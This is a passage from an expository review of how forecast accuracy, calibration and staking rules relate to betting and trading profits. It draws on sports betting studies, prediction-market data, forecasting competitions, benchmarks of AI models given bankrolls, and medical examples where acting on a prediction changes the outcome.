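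Hubáček and Šír describe the profits with variable stakes as statistically significant. But their standard errors come from ten training runs on the same games, so those errors don't reflect luck in the game results. The 1.7% profit is also the highest from six settings compared on the same seasons, and flat stakes lost money at every setting. The bookmakers' margins of roughly 2.5% to 4.5% account for much of the flat-stakes losses.

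The effect is clearer in a simulation without the bookmaker's margin. A bettor who picked 70.1% of winners, and whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the bookmaker's, made 11.2% with variable stakes. Another, who picked 71.5% of winners but whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.95, made 9.6%.

Walsh and Joshi (2024), in *Machine learning for sports betting*, found that choosing models by calibration was more profitable than choosing them by accuracy. They trained models on several NBA seasons and bet on one season at published odds. Models chosen for calibration returned 34.7% on average, while those chosen for accuracy lost 35.2%. The best result was a gain of 36.9% for the first group and 5.6% for the second.

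This is evidence in favor of calibration, and there is a theoretical reason to expect it. Accuracy here means the share of games in which the model's favorite wins, so it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. A bettor needs to know which side of the price the probability falls on. If a bet that pays $1 when a team wins costs 80 cents, forecasts of 75% and 85% favor the same team but call for opposite bets. The comparison does not show that calibration is a better guide than log loss.

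### Luck, selection and mistaken bets

Walsh and Joshi's returns are large enough to warrant caution. A flat bet of $1 at even odds wins or loses $1, so the average return over $n$ bets has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$ from luck alone. Over the 1,230 games of a full NBA regular season, this is about 3 percentage points, so chance would almost never produce a gap of 70 points. But if a strategy bets on only 50 games, or puts most of its money on 50 of them, the standard deviation rises to about 14 points. Returns of 35% are also far above anything Hubáček and Šír obtained in the same sport.

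Small edges take a long time to confirm. A bettor with a true advantage of 2% needs about 10,000 equal-sized bets at even odds before her expected profit is two standard errors above zero. Hubáček and Šír's nine seasons of data contained slightly fewer games. In Johnstone's simulations, scores ranked rival forecasters more reliably than trading profits did, which suggests the same difficulty.

Published records also tend to come from winners. Suppose 100 gamblers with no skill each make 1,000 flat bets at even odds. The luckiest will on average show a return of about 8%, and that record is the one likely to be published. Hubáček and Šír note that studies often use too few games, and that positive returns on large datasets are rare. Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing the model and staking rule before the test season starts.

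Choosing which bets to place creates a further bias, called the optimizer's curse. Suppose a market is exactly right at 50% for every game, while a model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A cautious gambler bets only when the model is more than 5 points above the price. On those games the model is on average 7.6 points too high, so she expects a return of about 15% but on average breaks even before costs. If she waits for a 10-point gap, her error grows, because she expects 24% and still breaks even. She could detect the error by checking the model's calibration on only the games she would bet on.

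### Picking winners and paying for them

Prediction markets let researchers compare millions of traders on the same kinds of contract. Joshua Della Vedova's 2026 paper, which Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarizes and quotes, covers 222 million trades on Polymarket. LeCompte's *Prediction Versus Execution* gives the period as November 2022 to February 2026. Della Vedova sorted nearly two million accounts by activity and, for each trade, assessed separately whether the trader picked the winning side and whether the price was good.

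Retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while accounts classed as bots picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. Among human traders, skill at picking the winning side was almost unrelated to skill at making money, with less than 1% of variance in common.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. A contract pays $1 if it wins, so for someone who buys equal numbers of contracts and holds them to the end, the average profit per contract is

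$$\text{share of contracts that win}-\text{average price paid}.$$

A trader who pays 50 cents per contract and wins 55% of the time makes an average of 5 cents on each. Another who pays 85 cents and wins 80% of the time loses an average of 5 cents, despite winning more often. Anyone can raise their win rate by buying favorites, so a high win rate is weak evidence that a trader's probabilities are good. Della Vedova's result shows that picking winners does not guarantee a profit, but it doesn't rule out that traders with a lower log loss earn more.

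Quantpedia reports that bots bought on average more than eight days before a contract's resolution, compared with about three days for casual traders, and that timing explained roughly 70% of the bots' advantage. The rest came from better order execution, including limit orders, which name a price and wait for someone to accept it. Della Vedova treats timing as part of execution, which is debatable because someone who buys at 50 cents before the price rises to 85 may have had a better forecast. But he also found that no group of traders picked winners more often than prices implied, which supports his view.

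The way accounts were sorted may also exaggerate the differences. Della Vedova classed an account as a bot if it made more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total. People who lose money early may stop trading and stay in the casual group, while those who make money keep trading until they are classed as bots.

He also examined 14.1 million option contracts on the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE). Forecasting and execution were again separable, but in this market the more accurate traders were also more profitable. Option traders choose a strike price and an expiry date as well as a direction, so the link between accuracy and profit depends on the market.

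*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.4 million users. About one in five losing traders had been right about the direction but lost mainly because they traded at poor prices. The top 1% of users took 76.5% of the profits. A Bloomberg News analysis carried in MyToken's *The House Always Wins* found that over 100,000 accounts had lost at least $1,000 since the start of 2025, almost twice as many as had made that much.

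Information seems to matter on Kalshi, a rival exchange. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) used 41.6 million trades to estimate how much prices move because some traders know more than the market makers who quote prices to them. The effect was larger in markets about a single company or person than in broad ones, yet market makers earned twice as much per contract in the single-name markets. Other traders bought "yes" too often in markets that mostly ended in "no", and their losses more than covered what the market makers lost to informed traders. A market maker can therefore profit from other people's bad forecasts without having the best forecast.

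### Teams that had to forecast and invest

The M6 competition scored the same teams on both forecasting and investing. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes twelve four-week rounds that began in March 2022 and covered 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds. In each round, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in the top fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on, and submitted a portfolio that could include bets on falling prices.

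The organizers scored forecasts with the ranked probability score and portfolios by total return divided by the standard deviation of daily returns. The benchmarks were a forecast that gave each quintile a 20% chance and a portfolio with equal amounts in all 100 assets.

Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 beat the investment benchmark and 11 beat both. If the two results had been independent, about 11 teams would have beaten both ($38\times47/163$). Among the 138 teams that submitted forecasts of their own, the correlation between forecast score and investment score was 0.04.

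This is weak evidence that better forecasts have no value for investors, because hardly any team had good forecasts. The median forecast score among teams on the full-year leaderboard was 0.162, slightly worse than the benchmark's 0.160. The 11 teams that beat both benchmarks improved on the forecasting benchmark by at most 2.2%. Skill varied so little among the top teams that a useful link between forecasting and investment performance would be hard to detect.

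The investment scores were also very noisy. Over about 240 trading days, the score of a portfolio with no expected return and independent daily returns would have a standard deviation of about 15. The scores of the 148 teams with portfolios of their own had a standard deviation of 9.8, so luck alone could account for the spread. Only 26 of the 163 teams made a new submission in every round, and 39 never changed their first one.

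Makridakis and colleagues report a higher correlation, 0.7, among the top fifth of teams by combined rank, but only 0.12 among the top 5%. The combined rank is the average of the two ranks being compared, so selecting teams by it can distort the correlation between them.

The forecasts also left out much of what an investor needs. The probability that an asset will be in the top fifth does not indicate how far its price will rise, or whether it will fall on the same days as the other assets in the portfolio. Many teams' portfolios had little connection with their forecasts. Even when their portfolios followed their forecasts, the best investors did not put more money into the assets they forecast more accurately.

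Even the 38 teams that beat the forecasting benchmark were overconfident. Outcomes to which they gave a probability above 30% happened less often than they forecast, and the gap widened as the probabilities rose. An investor who staked more on the more confident forecasts would have staked the most where the forecasts were least reliable.

*Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (Wright, 2026) tested a way to correct forecasts for a particular trading decision. Overconfident forecasts lead to large positions and frequent trades, which raise costs and run into limits on how much a fund may trade. Wright's method recalibrates the forecasts, giving most weight to errors that would change the trade most after costs. In tests on stock-index futures, it reduced the loss from trading decisions by over 30% compared with uncalibrated forecasts,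 and the share of decisions that hit a trading limit fell from 16.0% to 5.1%.

The trades still lost money during a market decline, although their Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by its variability, improved from −3.62 to −2.29. The smaller losses support calibrating for the decision, but staying out of the market would have been better than trading on either set of forecasts.

### Staking badly on a known probability

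In all these records, bad results could come from the forecast or from how people acted on it. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, largely separated these causes by giving players the probability. They told 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, that a simulated coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Each player started with $25 and had 30 minutes, enough for about 300 flips, to bet any part of their balance on heads or tails. Players kept their final balance, up to a $250 limit, which they learned about only when a bet could take them to it.

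A Kelly bettor would stake 20% of her money on heads every time. In simulations, players who staked a constant 10%, 15% or 20% reached the limit about 95% of the time. Those who staked 5% or 40% reached it about 70% of the time, so a player could stake much more or less than the best amount and still have a good chance of reaching the limit.

Only 21% of the real players reached the limit, which Haghani and Dewey counted as finishing with at least $200. Another 28% went bust, finishing with less than $2. The average payout was $91, compared with almost $240 for a player who used one of the better constant stakes.

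The players varied their bets erratically, although the average bet was a sensible-sounding 15% of a player's money. Someone who bets 5% on nine flips and everything on the tenth also averages about 15%, but has at least a 40% chance of losing everything on the tenth. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip, some of them on tails. Others raised their bets after losses, or bet small fixed amounts that made little use of their advantage.

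The experiment does not completely separate forecasting errors from staking errors. A quarter of the players who answered a question about the coin afterwards did not believe it had a 60% bias toward heads. Two thirds of all players bet on tails at least once, and those who did so most often were more likely to do it after a run of heads, as if tails were due. Their mistake was partly in their forecasts of individual flips. But betting everything on heads is a staking error even for someone who accepts the 60% figure.

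Sizing bets is also difficult when the advantage changes. Atanasov, Dana and colleagues (2019), in *Edge & Endowment Insensitivity in Bet Sizing*, asked how much of $100 people would bet at even odds on a coin with a 55% chance of heads and on one with a 60% chance. The Kelly stakes are $10 and $20, but people's bets on the two coins differ too little.

Training in finance did not prevent these errors. Only five of Haghani and Dewey's players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of those did poorly. One barely doubled his money, and the other had only broken even after about 100 flips.

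## Tests of AI forecasters given money

Haghani and Dewey's coin-betting experiment had only 61 participants. An AI model can give probabilities for thousands of events, and a program can then calculate what those forecasts would have earned under any staking rule. Since 2025, several groups have run such tests, mostly with simulated money.

### Three scores for the same forecasts

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a test in which AI models give probabilities for questions from the Kalshi exchange before the answers are known. Every model gets the same news reports and market prices, so the test does not depend on how well a model searches. The published results cover 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, about three quarters of them in sport.

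Each model gets a Brier score, a calibration error (the ECE described earlier) and an average return. To calculate the return, a program spends $1 on every market, buying whichever of "yes" or "no" has the higher expected payout under the model's forecast. A return of 1 means breaking even.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
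| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

Claude Sonnet 4 has the lowest calibration error of the five models but only the third-best Brier score, because the Brier score also depends on resolution, which is how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. The market price has the highest calibration error in the table but the second-best Brier score, so it probably has better resolution than most of the models.

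As with any flat bet, the only thing about a forecast that affects the return is whether it falls on the correct side of the price. The rule also forces a bet on every market, even when the model almost agrees with the price. Since $1 buys 50 contracts at 2 cents but barely one at 95 cents, a few long shots can determine the average, which makes the returns noisy. Among the five models, only GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout have 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap, so most of the ranking by return could be luck.

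The market's own return of 0.899 is roughly what someone would get back from buying "yes" on everything, so it doesn't measure the market's accuracy. To a forecaster who agrees with the price, "yes" and "no" look equally good, and the published rule is to buy "yes" when there is a tie.

None of the five models broke even. Yang and colleagues found that several models had better Brier scores than the market on forecasts made well in advance. But market prices reflected late news faster and became more accurate than the models as the events approached.

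### One set of forecasts, six ways to stake them

A single betting rule cannot show whether a model lost money through its forecasts or its stakes. Gu and colleagues applied several rules to the same forecasts, using 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket events. (They count the same model with a different prompt as a separate model, and mark it with a letter.)

Their profit theorem, described earlier, suggests that a forecaster who beats the market on the Brier score should buy contracts in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. They compared this with five other rules:

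- a Kelly-like rule, which divides the gap by one minus the price but spends a fixed budget
- bets of equal size on every market
- a single bet per event, on the market with the largest gap
- bets that get smaller as the gap grows, on the theory that large disagreements are usually mistakes
- full Kelly, which reinvests the whole bankroll after each bet

The table gives returns for five of the models, calculated from the differences that Gu and colleagues report.

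| Model | Proportional to gap | Kelly-like | Equal size | One per event | Smaller for large gaps | Full Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | 38.9% | 14.6% | 8.6% | 8.8% | −0.3% | −100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.0% | 12.2% | 2.2% | −19.3% | −4.6% | −100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.7% | 11.0% | 4.3% | −13.2% | −1.8% | +1,247% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | 16.8% | 8.2% | 3.8% | −3.5% | −1.8% | −100% |
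| GPT-5.5 (C) | 7.3% | 5.3% | −1.5% | 3.7% | 0.3% | −100% |

The forecasts within each row are identical, so the differences come from the stakes. Claude Fable 5 could have gained 29% or lost 19%, depending on the staking rule. Betting more on larger disagreements with the market helps only if those disagreements contain information. For the first three models, which all beat the market on the Brier score, the proportional rule's advantage over the other fixed-budget rules is statistically significant. For the two versions of GPT-5.5 it mostly is not, and for weaker models the choice between proportional, equal and Kelly-like stakes made little difference.

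Full Kelly betting lost everything for 17 of the 18 models. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, but the confidence interval for its return runs from a near-total loss to a gain of more than 200 million percent. Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to the overbetting described earlier.

But the comparison is unnecessarily harsh on Kelly betting. The other rules divide a fixed budget among the markets, so one bad bet cannot lose the whole budget. The formula printed in the paper also seems wrong for bets against an event, because it divides the gap by one minus the price instead of by the price. If a contract costs 90 cents and the forecast is 50%, the Kelly stake against the event is 44% of the bankroll, but the printed formula gives 400%. Gu and colleagues allow borrowing for stakes above 100%, which a correct Kelly stake at these prices would never require. If their program used the formula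 as printed, some of the bankruptcies came from the formula rather than from Kelly betting.

### Making money with a worse score than the market

Across all 18 models, score and profit mostly agreed when stakes were proportional to the gap. The five models that beat the market on the Brier score returned between 26% and 39%. Of the 13 that did not, only GPT-5.5 (B) had a return clearly above zero. It made 16.8%, with a confidence interval from 2.3% to 33.3%, although its Brier score was 0.0059 worse than the market's. (That deficit is small enough to be chance.)

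The profit theorem splits this return into a loss of 15.4 points because the model's score was worse than the market's and a gain of 32.2 points because its forecasts diverged from the market price. If the prices had been exactly right, the two would have cancelled out on average. GPT-5.5 (B) made a profit because its forecasts tended to differ from the price in the right direction, although they differed by too much.

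The same figures show by how much. Suppose a forecaster starts at the market price and moves only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward the forecast of GPT-5.5 (B). The improvement over the market's Brier score, in the same units as the return, is

$$16.8\,\lambda-32.2\,\lambda^2.$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is −15.4, the deficit above. It is positive whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.52 and highest at about 0.26. A forecaster who moved a quarter of the way from the price to the model's forecast would therefore have beaten the market. This weight was chosen and tested on the same data, so it would probably do less well on new events. Benter looked for the same kind of edge when he combined his model with the public odds.

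Gu and colleagues also used 27,516 real markets to simulate four forecasters with equal Brier scores. Each forecast was the market price moved up or down by a random amount, and the researchers controlled how often it moved toward the actual outcome. When all four beat the market by 0.05 on a version of the Brier score, they earned returns of 38% to 49% with proportional stakes. When all four trailed the market by 0.05, they lost 30% to 77%.

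A forecaster that stayed close to the price had the largest loss. Because it disagreed with the price so little, it could fall 0.05 behind in score only by moving the wrong way 93% of the time, which no real forecaster is likely to do. Its stakes were also small, so the same deficit in score was a larger share of the money it bet. A forecaster whose disagreements varied more in size moved the wrong way only about half the time and lost 30%. Forecasters with equal scores can therefore have very different returns, although real models would probably differ less than these simulated ones.

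Good calibration also did not prevent losses in an earlier set of models. Seven models with an average calibration error of 0.024 lost 8.6% on average, while three with an error of 0.082 lost 7.2%. This does not show that better calibration causes larger losses, because the difference of 1.4 points is smaller than the standard error for any one model and the two groups forecast different numbers of markets.

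### Twenty-six days on a real exchange

These returns assume that a bettor's own trades do not move the price, and the split into score and divergence leaves out fees. To test the method in real trading, Gu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 a Kalshi account with $200 for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, a program collected the model's forecasts and adjusted the account's positions, using stakes proportional to the gap.

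The account ended with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%, so a few trades made most of the money. One of the more profitable trades was a bet that President Trump would sign no executive orders between April 19 and 25. The model correctly dated a much-discussed order to April 18, the day before the period began, and the account made $19.23 on the market. Fees came to $26.31, about 13% of the starting capital, and only 236 of 396 attempted trades went through.

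Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial is too small to establish that the model can make money regularly. A much larger account would also move prices, which a $200 account hardly does. No second account used the same forecasts with different stakes, so the trial cannot show that the staking rule was responsible for the profit. The researchers also excluded a market on the top AI model of the month because its rules did not say which ranking would decide it. This exclusion was not part of the eligibility rules they had set in advance. Nicole Kagan, a co-author, works for Kalshi Research, and Kalshi has a commercial interest in people believing that good forecasts can be profitable.

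### A football season with a bankroll

In Prophet Arena and the comparison of staking rules, a program placed the bets. In KellyBench, which Grady and colleagues published in April 2026, the AI model itself had to build a statistical model of football, choose bets and manage a bankroll through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The AI model received past results, player statistics and odds, and it could write and run code. It had to bet on each of 120 matchdays, but the bet could be as small as a penny.

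Five AI models each played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss minus the market's | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 | 202 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 | 360 |
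| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 | 178 |

All five lost money on average. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended in bankruptcy.

Grady and colleagues conclude that the main cause was poor forecasting, since every model had a worse log loss than the market on the bets it placed. According to the growth identity, a full Kelly bettor at fair odds whose log loss was 0.016 worse than the market's would have about 16% of her money left after 115 bets. GPT-5.4 kept 92% because it bet much less than a full Kelly bettor would.

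The comparison includes only bets the agents chose, so the optimizer's curse probably makes their forecasts look worse than they were overall. A worse log loss does not rule out an edge, as GPT-5.5 (B) showed, but an edge here would have had to cover a bookmaker's margin of about 5%.

In one run, a forecasting error led to a staking error in the season's first match, when newly promoted Burnley played the champions, Manchester City. The statistical model that Claude Opus 4.6 had built gave Burnley a 40% chance of winning, while the odds implied 12.5%. The agent bet £17 of its £220 on Burnley and £11 on two other outcomes, and lost all three bets. It staked only a quarter of the Kelly amount, but a bet like this is bad at any reasonable fraction. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agents had no general method for promoted teams, whose past results are a poor guide to how they will do in a stronger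 league.

One GPT-5.4 run avoided this problem by using log loss to decide whether to bet. The agent found that its statistical model's log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the market's 0.971. It concluded that it had no advantage and bet a penny at a time on 60% of matchdays.

Agents also lost money by not carrying out their plans. In seven runs, an agent wrote a function to calculate Kelly stakes and never used it. In eight, the agent declared the season finished while matches remained, and in 13 it failed to use the betting tools correctly. In one run, Kimi K2.5 put 98% of its money on a single match through a garbled command. Following the plan would have prevented that loss but would not have made the forecasts better than the market's.

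Grady and colleagues also report that runs in which the agent kept updating its statistical model lost 11% on average, while runs in which it never updated the model lost 70%. The better AI models were more likely to update, so their other strengths may explain part of the difference.

Human results suggest the task was hard but perhaps not impossible. A person with two years' experience of football modeling spent up to a week on the problem and made 5.1% from 39 bets. That person's own probabilities implied that the same strategy would lose money 38% of the time. A deep learning researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%.

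The AI models' training data extends past the end of the season, so it may include some of the results. GPT-5.4 recalled the score of the Burnley match in its reasoning but followed its statistical model as instructed. Access to the results would have raised returns, so it cannot explain the losses.

### Almost the same forecasts, very different bets

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four models to forecast all 104 matches between June 11 and July 19. Each model made its forecast about a day before the match, when it could not have seen the result. It searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and chose a virtual bet of up to $100.

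| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Bets | Total staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% |
| Grok Expert | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% |
| Market odds | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – | – | – |

No model beat the market on the Brier score, though Grok and Claude beat it very slightly on log loss. The four models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Claude and Grok had almost identical scores, yet Claude had the worst return and Grok had the best.

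The difference came from what they bet on. Claude placed 58% of its bets against the market's favorite and lost 24% on those bets. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident of winning. Grok nearly always backed the favorite and staked more when it was more confident.

Claude was looking for outsiders whose chance of winning was higher than the odds implied, and its small disagreements with the odds were either wrong or unlucky. With 73 equal bets that each pay about two and a half to three times the stake, luck alone gives the return a standard deviation of around 15 percentage points, so Claude's loss is weak evidence that its strategy was bad.

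Grok's profit is equally weak evidence of skill. Someone who put $100 on the market's favorite in every match would have made $1,041, a 10% return, without making any forecasts. In this tournament, favorites won more often than their odds implied. For example, teams with an implied chance of about 62% won 78% of the time. Ding and colleagues warn that a single tournament is too short to rank the models precisely.

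### Good guesses with too much leverage

In the World Cup test, the bet limit prevented any model from ruining itself with a few bets. The investment firm Elm Wealth set no such limit in a game that let players borrow heavily. *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (June 17, 2026) describes how the firm gave four models the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with any mention of market moves removed, and let them bet on or against US shares and government bonds. The game covered 15 real trading days from 2008 to 2022, and each model played it ten times, starting with $1 million.

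| Model | Average daily return | Standard deviation of daily return | Sharpe ratio, per day | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.5% | 33.3% | 0.31 | $2,594,258 |
| ChatGPT | 3.9% | 19.4% | 0.21 | $1,472,347 |
| Grok | 4.5% | 34.8% | 0.12 | $968,181 |
| Gemini | 1.0% | 38.5% | 0.02 | $492,357 |

Grok and Gemini made money on an average day and still finished with less than they started with. Both typically bet 11 or 12 times their wealth on each market. Wealth compounds at a rate of roughly the average return $\mu$ minus half the variance $\sigma^2$. If a player multiplies every bet by $k$, the growth rate becomes about

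$$k\mu-\tfrac12k^2\sigma^2.$$

Grok's growth rate was about −1.6% a day at the stakes it chose. With bets 60% smaller, the rate would have been about +0.8%, and Elm Wealth calculates that Grok would have finished with $1.27 million. Gemini would have had to cut its bets by 90% to end with a tiny profit.

A more capable version of Gemini forecast better but also bet more. Its Sharpe ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.16, yet it finished with only $530,322. Elm Wealth then told the models to read a book on bet sizing, which it describes as its own, before playing. Gemini's daily standard deviation fell from 53% to 10%, and it finished with $1.30 million, although it was only slightly better at guessing the direction of the markets. Claude's average final wealth fell from $3.3 million to $1.4 million because it had been winning with large bets. Elm Wealth suspects that the book made Claude and ChatGPT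 a little too cautious.

When Elm Wealth asked all four models to bet on a biased coin, they gave excellent answers based on the Kelly criterion. But they did not apply it to shares and bonds, where nobody told them their chance of winning.

Fifteen trading days are too few to show that any of these models can predict markets. The standard error of a daily Sharpe ratio over 15 days is about 0.26, so the true ratios for Grok and Gemini could easily be zero. Repeating the same days ten times does not help much, since Gemini made similar bets each time. The finding about leverage is more reliable because it follows from the size of the bets. Elm Wealth told the models to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor, and estimates that even with a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, such a person should accept a standard deviation of no more than 15% a day.

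### Telling the causes apart

An AI forecaster can lose money because it has no edge, bets the wrong amounts, pays trading costs that exceed its edge, or does not follow its own plan. If a study reports only a forecast score and a final balance, readers cannot tell which of these caused a loss.

In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict whether the price of Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay about level the next day. They trained it on past data with log loss, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trained model was right more often than the original but earned less in simulated trading.

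Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which ignored both risk and the size of price movements. Taleb's examples make this explanation plausible. But *The Losing Winner* measures classification accuracy, which is not a proper score of the model's probabilities, so it does not show that a better log loss led to lower profits.

The table shows which causes each test can identify.

| Test | No edge | Wrong stake | Trading costs | Plan not carried out |
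|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena | Partly | No | No | Does not arise |
| Comparison of staking rules | Yes | Yes | Partly | Does not arise |
| Live Kalshi account | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| KellyBench | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| World Cup | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newspaper trading game | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Bitcoin trading | No | No | No | No |

To find out whether a forecaster has an edge over the market, researchers need both sets of probabilities for the same events. They should also check, as Benter did, whether combining the forecaster's probabilities with the market's gives a better score than using the market's alone. Gu and colleagues report enough data for this check. The World Cup data would allow it too, but 104 matches may be too few for a clear answer.

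To isolate the effect of stakes, a test must keep the forecasts fixed, as Gu and colleagues did. Elm Wealth's calculation with smaller bets also keeps them fixed, which isolates the effect of leverage. Its experiment with the book comes close to isolating the effect of stakes, but the models made new forecasts after reading it. Ding and colleagues published every probability, stake and price, so anyone can recalculate the World Cup returns under another staking rule.

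Trading costs are the easiest to estimate when a study publishes its odds. The World Cup odds included an average margin of about 5%. If every winning bet had paid 5% more, Claude would have lost about 14% instead of 18%, so the margin explains only a small part of its loss. In KellyBench, a similar margin could cause larger losses over a season, because an agent that reinvests its winnings pays the margin on the same money repeatedly.

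Detecting a plan that an agent failed to carry out requires a record of both what it intended and what it did. Grady and colleagues found the unused Kelly functions by reading the agents' code and reasoning. The run with the garbled command would have looked like an extreme case of overbetting if they had seen only the final balances.

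## Cases in which acting changes what was predicted

People often act on a forecast to change what happens. A doctor who predicts that a patient will probably die, for example, tries to prevent it. A bet on a football match, by contrast, does not change who wins. The guarantees in the earlier sections assume that the forecast probabilities still hold after someone acts on them. If the probabilities change, even a forecaster with no excess log loss can lead people to the worse action.

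### Seeing an action and choosing it

Suppose half of a hospital's pneumonia patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill, and intensive care halves the risk of death for both groups. Doctors send 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones to intensive care, but they don't record severity.

| | Risk, severe cases | Risk, mild cases | Deaths among patients who got this care | Deaths if everyone got it |
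|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 20% | 2% | 18.2% | 11% |
| Ordinary ward | 40% | 4% | 7.6% | 22% |

More of the intensive-care patients died because most of them were already severely ill. Statisticians write $P(y\mid a)$ for the probability of outcome $y$ among cases where they observed action $a$, and $P(y\mid do(a))$ for its probability if someone chooses $a$ regardless of the usual reasons for it. Here $P(\text{death}\mid \text{intensive care})$ is 18.2% and $P(\text{death}\mid do(\text{intensive care}))$ is 11%.

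A model that knows only the treatment gets its lowest possible log loss on these records, 0.372, by predicting an 18.2% risk of death with intensive care and 7.6% on the ward. A model that predicted 11% and 22% would score 0.421. But a hospital that used the first model to choose treatments would send everyone to the ward, even if the model had more records of the same kind, and twice as many patients would die as if everyone had received intensive care.

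### Why asthma looked protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar problem in a US project from the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

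The following table uses invented numbers for 1,000 patients.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 100 | 900 |
| Risk of death with usual hospital care | 5% | 11% |
| Risk of death at home | 30% | 14% |

If a model knows only whether a patient has asthma, its best possible log loss on past records is 0.332, which it gets by predicting 5% and 11%. Suppose the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. Then 30 asthma patients die instead of 5, and total deaths rise from 104 to 129. A model that correctly gave the risks at home, 30% and 14%, would have a log loss of 0.355 on the same records, worse than the 0.334 from giving everyone the base rate. (Net benefit calculated from these records would also favor sending the asthma patients home.)

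The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, their area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew how to correct a network for asthma, but they could not tell what other such patterns it had learned.

Caruana and colleagues later took data on 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died, and fitted a model with a separate, readable term for almost every feature. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. The model assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too got earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete or redraw such a term, but has to know from medicine that it is misleading, because the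 records support it. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model would suit health insurers. They need to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get, and the model predicts that correctly.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Using a model can also change outcomes in a way that makes the model look better. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer patients because of the side effects, so it limits treatment to those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from them, even though it works better on fast-growing tumors and they would have benefited.

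Suppose the two kinds of tumor are equally common. Of patients with slow-growing tumors, 60% survive six months whether or not they are treated. Of patients with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive six months if treated and 20% if not.

| | Before the model, everyone treated | After, same model | After, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: forecast and actual survival | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% |
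| Fast-growing: forecast and actual survival | 40%, 40% | 40%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Log loss | 0.673 | 0.632 | 0.587 |
| Patients who survive | 50% | 40% | 40% |

After the hospital starts using the model, withholding treatment makes the deaths easier to predict, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better and its log loss improves. Retraining makes the model perfectly calibrated again and gives the hospital even more reason to withhold treatment.

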